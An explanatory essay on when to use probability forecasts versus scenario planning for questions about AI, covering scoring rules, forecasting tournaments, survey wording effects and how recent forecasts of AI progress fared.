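# Choosing between probability forecasts and scenarios for questions about AI

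## Probability forecasts, scenarios and earlier rules for choosing between them

Probability forecasting and scenario planning are two ways of preparing for future events. A probability forecast is an estimate, from 0 to 100%, of the chance that a clearly defined outcome will happen by a stated date. After that date, anyone can score the forecast against what happened. A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go. Planners write several and test their plans against each, without predicting that any of them will come true.

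Questions about artificial intelligence (AI) vary in how well they suit probability forecasts. One that suits them well is whether any AI system will score at least 80% on a particular public benchmark within the next six months. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a published scoring method, so the question has a yes-or-no answer and usually a record of earlier scores. It also has a deadline, so a forecaster who put the probability at 65% would learn within six months how it turned out. A question that suits them poorly is how AI will change the balance of power between states. It has no deadline, the balance of power has no agreed unit, and the answer depends partly on what governments do in response to their own expectations. It is hard to say what outcome a 65% probability would refer to.

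### Probability forecasts and how to score them

Words convey a probability less clearly than a number does. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%. According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, the Chiefs wrote to President Kennedy only that there was "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean that the odds were good.

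A probability forecast also needs an outcome that people cannot argue about afterwards, so forecasters write resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether the outcome happened. For the benchmark, these would settle which version of the test counts, whose published score counts, and whether the system may use outside tools. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in the *Foreign Affairs* article *A Better Crystal Ball*, describe the clairvoyance test, which a question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. "Will I fall in love?" fails the test, but "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes.

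The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster has made three forecasts about AI:

| Outcome | Stated probability | Result | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system passes the benchmark threshold by the deadline | 80% | Happened (1) | 0.2² = 0.04 |
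| A particular AI bill becomes law this year | 30% | Did not happen (0) | 0.3² = 0.09 |
| A particular company releases a new model by March | 60% | Did not happen (0) | 0.6² = 0.36 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.49, so the Brier score is 0.49 / 3, or about 0.16. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so if the forecaster had put 90% on the model release, its squared gap would have been 0.81 and the score about 0.31, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

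The Brier score, where lower is better, gives forecasters an incentive to state the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The term (q − p)² is the expected penalty for stating something other than one's belief, and it is zero only when q equals p. The remaining term, p(1 − p), comes from the unpredictability of the event. It is 0.25 for a fair coin and 0.09 for an event that is 90% likely.

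A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that events called 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Judging calibration takes many forecasts. In a study that the political scientist Philip Tetlock published in 2005, events that experts had declared 100% certain happened only 80% of the time. Well-calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. If one AI bill in ten becomes law, a forecaster who says 10% about every bill will be well calibrated but won't help anyone tell which one will pass. That one in ten is a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class.

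Policymakers often need a conditional forecast, the probability of an outcome if some other event happens or a policy takes effect. An example is the probability that a country trains a leading model by 2028 if its rivals stop selling it chips.

### Scenarios, from RAND to Shell

Scenario planning grew out of nuclear strategy, a field with almost no past cases. RAND, the research organisation that the US Air Force set up after the Second World War, first tried to calculate a strategy. According to Scoblic and Tetlock, its early model produced a plan for a fleet of ageing turboprop bombers that carried no bombs and served only to swamp Soviet air defences. Herman Kahn, a physicist and mathematician at RAND, turned instead to invented histories to give policymakers "ersatz experience" of situations that nobody had lived through.

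Royal Dutch Shell made scenario planning famous in business. In the early 1970s, before the 1973 oil price shock, its planner Pierre Wack and his colleagues wrote scenarios in which oil-producing governments held back supply and prices jumped. Wack cared less about predicting the date than about changing how Shell's managers understood the oil market. This is the best-known argument for scenarios, but it is a single success, told without a count of the scenario sets that proved useless.

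Modern scenario planners often combine two uncertainties, each with two possible outcomes, to produce four scenarios. RAND's 2020 report on Chinese grand strategy ended with four scenarios for China thirty years on: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. A set like this gives planners a range of conditions that a plan has to survive. They can then watch for signposts, which are observable events that are more likely in one scenario than in the others. For example, Chinese growth above 10% in a single year would fit the triumphant scenario far better than the stagnant one.

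### The Good Judgment Project

Much of the evidence that people can estimate useful probabilities for political events comes from a tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community. Five university-based research programmes competed to produce the most accurate probabilities for questions that the intelligence community chose. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, count more than 200 questions in the first two years, on subjects from crude oil prices to clashes in the East China Sea. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made over two years.

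The forecasting horizon, the time between making a forecast and learning the result, was short. It was between a month and a year for most questions, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, and the organisers picked questions whose reasonable answers lay between 10% and 90%. They scored forecasts with the original form of the Brier score, which adds the squared error for "no" to the squared error for "yes". This gives double the score of the form that counts only "yes", so a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.5 instead of 0.25.

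Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which won. Its researchers randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions. Some were trained to avoid common biases, some worked in teams or traded on prediction markets, and a control group worked alone without training. The project's best method of combining forecasts beat the simple average of the control group by 60% and the other programmes by 40%. Training and working with others each brought a gain of about 10%, and better statistical methods for combining forecasts added another 35%. Much of the 60% gain therefore came from pooling forecasts, so a lone forecaster is unlikely to match it.

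Each year the project also put its top 2% of forecasters in teams of their own. These were the first superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments. Tetlock and colleagues found that their accuracy did not fall back towards the average from one year to the next, although sceptics had attributed it to luck and expected it to fall. In the second year, the superforecasters' averaged forecasts beat IARPA's targets for the fourth year.

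Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts from the project to coarser scales, including the seven verbal categories that US intelligence analysts use, and the forecasts consistently became less accurate. The loss of accuracy also appeared in the longer-range forecasts in the data and did not depend on extreme probabilities.

All of this evidence supports giving a probability for the benchmark question. But it is weak evidence about the questions IARPA filtered out. These included questions that take many years to resolve and questions about events with a probability of perhaps 1% or less, and both kinds matter a great deal for AI.

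### Risk, uncertainty and the dispute of 2020

The disagreement between users of the two methods goes back to a distinction between risk and uncertainty that the American economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Risk covers chances that people can measure, either from the symmetry of a die or from statistics on many similar cases, such as house fires. Uncertainty covers situations so nearly unique that nobody can assemble a group of comparable cases. In 1937 John Maynard Keynes similarly wrote "We simply do not know" about matters with no basis for calculating a probability.

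In Scoblic and Tetlock's account of the modern debate, scenario planners maintain that there are so many possible futures that one can rank them only by plausibility. Forecasters believe that they can estimate the odds, and so turn uncertainty into risk.

Forecasters add that there is no consistent evidence that scenario planning helps, and that good stories mislead. Each added detail makes a story less probable but often more convincing. People may rate a war with China that starts with a clash in the Taiwan Strait as more likely than a war with China from any cause, even though the second includes the first and so must be at least as likely.

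The case against relying on forecasts alone is that a question precise enough to score is often too narrow to guide a decision. A skilled forecaster can estimate the chance that a skirmish in the South China Sea kills at least two Americans by 31 December, but policymakers want to know how far China will threaten US interests over decades. Another problem is that even the best forecasters, as Scoblic and Tetlock concede, do little better than random guessing on events three to five years away.

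Tetlock and Scoblic propose combining scenarios with short-run probability forecasts that indicate which scenario is emerging. The journal *Foresight* printed six commentaries on the idea. In their reply, *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (2021), Tetlock and Scoblic acknowledge that several commentators doubted it would work under deep uncertainty, where the odds may be impossible to quantify.

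The tournament results bear on Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, though not on the whole dispute. Knight would have called it uncertain whether the president of Tunisia would flee into exile within six months, because that is close to a unique event. Yet the best forecasters handled such questions by looking up how often roughly similar things had happened and adjusting for the particular case, so a loose reference class was enough. Calling an event unique therefore does not rule out forecasting it. It is more useful to know whether people's probabilities for a question have beaten a simple alternative when scored. We can check this for a benchmark result, but for the balance of power in 2050 we cannot until long after the decisions are made.

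### Three earlier rules

Forecasting researchers and business strategists had tried to match methods to questions well before 2020. Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos open their textbook with a section called *What can be forecast?*, where they say predictability depends on three things: how well we understand the factors that contribute to an outcome, how much data we have, and whether the forecasts can affect the outcome. Electricity demand is predictable on all three counts, because temperature drives most of it, the records are long, and a forecast does not change the weather. Exchange rates have plenty of data, but the factors behind them are poorly understood and forecasts can affect them. If traders believe a forecast that a currency will rise, they buy it immediately, which pushes the price up.

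Hyndman later added to the list. *Hyndman's 5 Conditions for Easy Forecasting* (2021), a post on the blog of the statistical software company SAS, takes two more conditions from a podcast interview: the future resembles the past, and there is little unexplained variation. *Why does forecasting fail?*, a chapter of an online textbook on demand forecasting, includes a sixth factor, how far ahead the forecast looks. Even with all six, the list is only a guide to how accurate a forecast will be, and it includes no alternative for a planner to use when accuracy is likely to be poor. Where no data exist, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos recommend forecasting by judgement.

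In *Selecting Forecasting Methods*, J. Scott Armstrong (2001), a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School, condensed earlier studies into a flow chart that leads to one of ten methods. The first question is whether the forecaster has enough objective data. If so, Armstrong recommends quantitative methods, which range from extending a trend to building an econometric model, a set of equations that relates the quantity to its causes. He prefers causal models when the forecaster understands the relationships and expects large changes. Causal methods beat simple ones in all seven studies of long-range forecasts that he had found.

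Without enough data, the forecaster turns to structured judgement, and the choice of method again depends on whether large changes are likely. If they are not, asking a few experts is enough. If they are, and a few decision makers are in conflict, Armstrong suggests having people act out the parties' roles, or looking at similar cases if any exist. His example of similar cases comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was on a team preparing a new curriculum for Israeli schools. Team members guessed that their proposal would take 18 to 30 months. One of them then recalled that about 40% of the teams on comparable projects had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years.

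All ten of Armstrong's methods produce a forecast, and scenarios are not among them. The chart has no branch for questions that every method answers badly or for forecasts that affect the events they predict.

Scenarios do have a place in the scheme of three McKinsey consultants. Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie (1997), in *Strategy Under Uncertainty*, sort business decisions by the uncertainty that is left after the best possible analysis:

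- At level 1 the future is clear enough for a single forecast to settle the strategy, as when an airline responds to a cheap competitor at one of its hubs.
- At level 2 there are a few distinct outcomes, such as a law that passes or fails. They recommend decision analysis, with a probability for each outcome where possible.
- Level 3 is a continuous range. A company entering India might know only that between 10% and 30% of customers will buy its product. Here they recommend scenario planning.
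- Level 4 is true ambiguity, where nobody can even list the variables that matter. Their example is investing in Russia in 1992, and their tools are analogies and pattern recognition.

The scheme rightly avoids treating the world as either predictable or hopeless, but it gives planners no procedure for deciding which level a problem is at. The authors judged in 1997 that at least half of strategy problems sat at levels 2 or 3 and most of the rest at level 1. After the financial crisis, Courtney told McKinsey Quarterly that the most important decisions sat at levels 3 and 4. Both statements rest on a consultant's experience. Hinesight's *Foresight Classics*, a foresight teacher's rereading of Courtney's later book, accepts that scenarios suit levels 2 and 3 but finds little help for level 4.

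The levels also exclude some questions that can be forecast. In 1995 US long-distance telephone companies were waiting to see whether Congress would deregulate their industry, and Courtney and colleagues wrote that no amount of analysis could have predicted the outcome. But whether a bill will become law by a given date is the kind of question used in forecasting tournaments, and a good probability would have helped the companies time their investments. A forecaster can also spread probabilities across the Indian range of 10% to 30% and score them later.

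### Four tests drawn from these rules

The three rules together include most of the features a planner needs to check before choosing a method. Four questions cover these features.

None of the three rules covers cycle time, which is how long one round of forecast, result and correction takes for a type of question. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos leave time out of their three conditions, and Armstrong treats it mainly as a sign that large changes are coming. A forecaster who misjudges a benchmark in June can correct the method before December, but someone who misjudges the military balance of 2050 has no chance to correct the method and try again.

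The question of whether past cases exist comes from the data condition in the textbook and the first branch of Armstrong's chart. Both mainly concern long series of measurements, which many AI questions lack. The tournaments suggest that a reference class of roughly similar events is enough, but people can disagree about which events are similar.

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts, an effect forecasters call reflexivity. Only the textbook rule includes it. The effect can work in either direction: a forecast that a currency will rise helps to lift it, while a forecast that a pandemic will overwhelm intensive care may prompt a lockdown that frees the beds. Courtney and colleagues describe something similar in firms that set out to reshape their markets, but there the change comes from the firm's investment rather than from a published prediction.

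Do sudden breaks drive the outcome? A discontinuity is a jump or break that the earlier trend gave no reason to expect. Hyndman's later condition that the future resembles the past concerns such breaks, as do the political shocks at level 4. Armstrong's branch on large changes is similar but does not separate sudden changes from smooth ones. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the task time horizon, which measures the length, in human working time, of tasks that an AI completes at a given success rate. If that length doubles at a steady pace, it will grow enormously in a few years while staying on its trend. A forecaster can then use the trend baseline, which extends the current trend or, for quantities that barely move, assumes no change. The baseline fails when the pace itself breaks, and a long record of steady doubling does not show when that will happen.

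## Stating the question and the decision it serves

Rewording a question can change the result of all four tests. "When will AI replace software engineers?" could mean when an AI system will first be able to do the work, when a company will stop hiring engineers, or when the number of people who hold the job will fall. Before applying any test, a planner has to work out who needs the answer and what they will do with it.

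### From the decision to the question

A software company setting next year's hiring budget can often use a probability. Suppose it can pay $1 million now to keep contractors on call, which would prevent a $5 million loss if its AI tools fail to do the work planned for them. Paying is worth it if the chance of failure is above 1/5, or 20%. In general, a precaution that costs C and prevents a loss L is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above C/L. If two forecasters say 50% and 80%, they don't need to settle their disagreement, because the company should pay either way. If they say 10% and 30%, the company needs a better forecast, because the 20% threshold is between them.

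A labour ministry that funds retraining needs a rough estimate of how many engineers will lose their jobs, early enough to open courses. A student choosing a degree in 2027 is preparing for a career that could last until the 2070s, and has to choose long before anyone can score a forecast for that period. A range of scenarios is more useful to the student, who can look for a degree that would be worth having in most of them.

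Forecasts can also fail to help because they leave out the choice being made. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that a decision maker who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a given policy would change that chance. They recommend conditional forecasts. For example, the ministry could ask how many engineers will be out of work in 2030 if it subsidises retraining, and how many if it doesn't.

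### Capability, deployment and societal transformation

Much of the RAND report concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that AGI forecasts often treat as one. Capability begins when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment begins when widely used products or workflows include that ability. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, security or relations between states become large enough to measure.

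The question about software engineers splits in the same way:

- When will an AI system exist that can do a software engineer's whole job?
- When will software companies routinely give such a system the work they now give engineers?
- When will the number of engineers, or their pay, fall measurably as a result?

Someone who expects the first in 2030 and someone who expects no large effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

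The gaps between stages have sometimes been long. In US manufacturing, productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. The forecaster Patrick Molgaard, quoted in Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, notes that the number of photographic process workers took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, although their work was already practically obsolete. AI could spread faster than electricity because companies can distribute software over the internet, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues add that very capable systems might speed up their own deployment.

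The stage that matters depends on the decision. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing safety and security measures on capability, since a dangerous ability can do harm before many people use it. They suggest labour and education policy can follow measured economic effects, which leave more time to observe and adjust. That is reasonable if jobs disappear as slowly as they did in photography, but if they disappear within a year or two, a ministry that waits for employment figures will open its training courses too late.

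### The 69-year gap in the survey of AI researchers

The wording of a question can change specialists' forecasts by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. In it, 1,714 respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On a separate question, 774 respondents estimated when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the milestone for all tasks by 2047 and of the one for all occupations by 2116.

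In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the second date was more than sixty years after the first. It should have been about the same or earlier, because an occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every occupation.

Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they offer several possibilities. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Some respondents may also have answered about adoption, although both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". The RAND report also confuses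 the two when it describes the 2116 estimate as requiring economic deployment.

The format of the answer mattered too. Half of the respondents gave the probability of a milestone within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's answers put the 50% date 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away. Grace and colleagues gave the two formats equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate, so the 2047 date is a compromise between them. Anyone who commissions a forecast like this should ask for it in more than one wording and format. If the answers differ by decades, the average depends too much on how the question was asked to be used for planning.

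### Questions that can be scored and questions that matter

Resolution criteria usually narrow a broad idea, and for AGI this tends to bring the forecast date forward. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date on the forecasting platform Metaculus was about 2033 in early 2026, under resolution criteria that set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI. A system that met a broad definition would generally meet these criteria too, but a system could meet them and still be unable to run a software project. The first system to meet the criteria should therefore arrive no later than AGI in the broad sense, and probably earlier. It is hard to say how much of the gap between the 2033 and 2047 dates this explains, because the dates come from different groups of people, who gave them more than two years apart.

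One way to keep a broad definition is to let a panel decide whether it has been met. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes asking a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that AGI existed. The definition required a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert put the chance at 80% and, if it happened, expected it in 2050. A forecaster who held both views, taking 2050 as the median date, would give a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of AGI by 2050.

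This kind of vote measures the panel's opinion, and readers can easily mistake a forecast of that opinion for a forecast of events. In another question, panelists estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the state of AI most closely matched a "rapid" progress scenario. The average answer was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, and it reworded both the report and *Introducing LEAP* after readers objected. A panelist could expect 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario and still be almost certain that it would not happen.

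### Four versions of the software engineer question

The table gives four scorable versions of "When will AI replace software engineers?" The second and fourth are close to questions that forecasters have already answered.

| Version | Question | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Will any AI system solve at least 90% of the tasks in a named coding benchmark by 31 December 2027? | Capability |
| Task time horizon | When will an AI model first achieve 80% success on software tasks that take human experts eight hours or more? | Capability |
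| Company staffing | Will a named software company employ fewer than half as many engineers in December 2028 as in December 2025? | Deployment |
| Employment | By what percentage will the number of US software developers change between 2025 and 2030? | Transformation |

The benchmark version of the question is the easiest to score but the least like the actual job. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, uses automated tests to score fixes for 500 real bugs from twelve Python projects. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, it mainly tests simple repairs. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their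 accepting only 68% of the human fixes that the projects had originally adopted. Some of the rejected fixes had poor code quality, while others broke other code or did not solve the problem.

METR does not conclude that the models could not have done better, since they had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model dated from 2025. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests can also be too strict, since those written to check one particular fix may reject other correct ones. Benchmarks also saturate, often within two years, as models approach the maximum score.

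The task time horizon version comes closer to the job because it measures how much work a system can do unaided. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would reach the eight-hour mark by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028. But an 80% success rate means one task in five fails. If a week's work consisted of five such tasks in a row, failures were independent, and nobody corrected the errors, all five would succeed about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The measure also leaves out work that doesn't come as a defined task, such as finding out what a customer wants.

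Staffing at a single company shows what an employer has done, which a test of capability cannot, but it does not show why. The company may have lost customers, moved work abroad or replaced employees with contractors, and one forecaster on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* doubts that AI directly caused most of the job losses blamed on it. One company may also be unlike the rest. Metaculus has a broader question about how many Fortune 500 companies will have fewer than 5,000 employees. The median forecast is 46 in 2030 and 56 in 2035, but the question counts every kind of worker.

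The employment version is closest to what the labour ministry wants to know. Metaculus uses occupational statistics from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which have fixed definitions for each job. Asterisk's earlier *AI Isn’t Coming for Tech Jobs—Yet* used the same source but counted all "Computer and Mathematical Occupations", which makes changes among developers harder to see. On 5 December 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was that the US would have 6.7% fewer software developers in 2030 than in 2025. So one group of forecasters expects AI to do day-long software tasks fairly reliably by about 2030, while another expects most developers to still have jobs then.

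The employment version does not identify the cause of a change. Some forecasters commenting on Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as software developers* argue that cheaper software will lead companies to start more projects, which could raise employment even if AI does much of the coding. Conditional forecasts help to separate these effects. For US employment as a whole, the median forecast for 2035 is a fall of 2.2%, but a rise of 0.7% if AI benchmark scores stagnate. The difference is only a rough guide to the effect of AI, because whatever made progress stall might also affect jobs.

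### The chance of an event and the size of its consequences

Suppose the ministry asks whether a region with 100,000 developers will lose at least 10% of those jobs by 2030. Two forecasters both say 20%, but they have different futures in mind:

| Outcome by 2030 | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| No jobs lost | 80% | 80% |
| 12,000 jobs lost | 20% | 10% |
| 60,000 jobs lost | 0% | 10% |
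| Expected loss | 2,400 jobs | 7,200 jobs |

Forecasters A and B will get the same Brier score on the yes-or-no question whatever happens, although B expects three times the loss that A does and the ministry would need a very different plan if B is right.

Taleb and Tetlock (2013), in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, distinguish yes-or-no predictions from exposures whose size varies. They write that a few observers before 1914 foresaw a war between the great powers, but virtually nobody foresaw that it would kill 20 million people. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, tells of a trader who thought the market would probably rise but bet on a fall. The trader was being consistent, because a fall, though unlikely, would be very large.

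The gap is widest for quantities with fat tails, where extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. In a power law, the chance of exceeding a high threshold K shrinks in proportion to K^−α, and events above K average α/(α − 1) times K, however high K is. That average is twice the threshold when α = 2 and almost eight times the threshold when α = 1.15, a value Taleb uses. The formula fits war deaths or company sales better than job losses in one occupation, which have a ceiling.

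One remedy is to ask for a whole distribution. Metaculus does this for developer jobs, and the middle half of its forecast for 2030 runs from a fall of 21.9% to a rise of 5.3%. For extreme outcomes, *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) suggests a logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another 0.1%, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.98 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. The paper acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the methods behind superforecasting work for such rare events.

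Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners spend less effort on the exact probability of extreme cases and prepare for AGI as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing how likely it is. This works while preparation is cheap. Tetlock and colleagues object that serious preparation soon becomes expensive, so planners have to choose between threats, and the choice depends on probabilities whether or not anyone states them. The ministry could draft a plan for the loss of 60,000 jobs without a forecast, but it would need at least a rough probability to decide whether to pay for 60,000 training places in advance.

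## How well forecasts about AI have done

Few forecasts about AI have reached their deadlines. Those that have are mostly from a 2022 tournament, a survey about the year 2025, the scenario *AI 2027* and an expert panel that began in 2025. The longest gap between forecast and result is about three years.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether those who were more accurate on short-run questions tended to hold a particular view of long-run risk. Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams that discussed the questions and wrote up the best arguments for higher and lower forecasts.

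The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to a post that Bridget Williams wrote with the organisers. Another post by the Forecasting Research Institute reverses the two numbers, but that must be wrong, because Williams also reports that 89 superforecasters completed a survey before the tournament began. The organisers found some of the experts through groups that work on existential risk, so the experts were probably more worried about such risks than their fields as a whole.

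The tournament had 172 questions, and the answers to 38 of them were known by mid-2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that occurred:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
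| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the logarithmic score, where lower is better, these probabilities give the superforecasters an average of 2.6 and the experts 1.6. A forecaster who had given each result 50% would have scored 0.7. Both groups did badly, and the superforecasters did worse than the experts despite having the best general forecasting record.

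The four misses are closer to one mistake than to four independent ones, because all four results depended on how fast language models improved between 2022 and 2025. Anyone who misjudged that pace would have missed all of them. The forecasters also stopped updating their predictions on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Superforecasters and experts overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

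Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual participants did not beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change or extending the current trend.

The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Suppose a rule gives a bioweapon attack a probability of 0% and a careful forecaster gives it 3%. If no attack happens, the rule's Brier score is 0 and the forecaster's is 0.0009, so the rule scores better. It would do so on every such question until the year of an attack, and then it would fail completely. The result is good evidence that forecasts of slow-moving quantities should start from the trend, but it doesn't show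 how well a trend baseline would warn of a rare disaster.

The median of the group's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

The organisers also sorted participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their views on risks up to 2100. The correlations between accuracy and those views were all close to zero. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), helps to explain why. Experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters about long-run threats, especially from AI, and four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. If two people agree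 about 2025 and disagree only about 2100, the results from 2025 cannot show whose forecast for 2100 is better.

Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when a result is unlikely to embarrass them soon. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

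### Forecasts for 2025

Within three years, a new generation of AI systems had made the 2022 forecasts inaccurate. A survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, covered a shorter period, asking people around the start of 2025 to forecast several measures of AI for the end of that year. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the survey's organisers, describes the 421 respondents as mostly junior AI professionals. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

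Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. If they were well calibrated, about 80% of these ranges would have contained the result.

| Measure | When forecast | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
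| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

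The benchmark forecasts were well calibrated overall. About 81% of the ranges for the five benchmarks contained the result, almost exactly the share that good calibration requires. The largest miss was on Cybench, where some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because doing well on a hacking test would invite scrutiny.

The FrontierMath forecast was less precise than it looks. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the highest reported score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final score before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. If the survey had closed a few weeks earlier, the forecast would have missed by much more.

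Of the measures in the table, revenue had the least accurate forecasts. This was partly because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure, OpenAI's revenue for August 2024. By the end of that year, the companies' combined annualised revenue was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8 times. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given $19.2 billion, which was $11 billion too low. Respondents who thought AI was advancing unusually fast also underestimated its revenue.

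Forecasters overestimated how much public opinion would change. A few expected more than 5% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, because they thought job losses and fears about safety would attract attention in 2025. The share rose from about 0.4% to 0.625%.

Another set of questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models posed. The median forecast was 60% for a rise in the cybersecurity rating, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three rose. The Brier score of these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%. Three questions are too few to show much about forecasting skill, but they illustrate how hard it is to forecast a company's classification of its own products. OpenAI removed a fourth category, persuasion, from its framework in April 2025,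 so nobody could score the forecast for it.

The survey also supports the tournament's finding about long-run views. Respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 scored about the same on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later. Part of the disagreement over long-run timelines is about what benchmarks measure. Two people can expect the same scores next year and still disagree by decades about when AI will transform the economy, because one thinks high scores matter much less for real work than the other does.

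### The predictions in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, published in April 2025. It describes how AI companies might automate their own research and reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by the end of 2027. It includes many numbers that readers could check.

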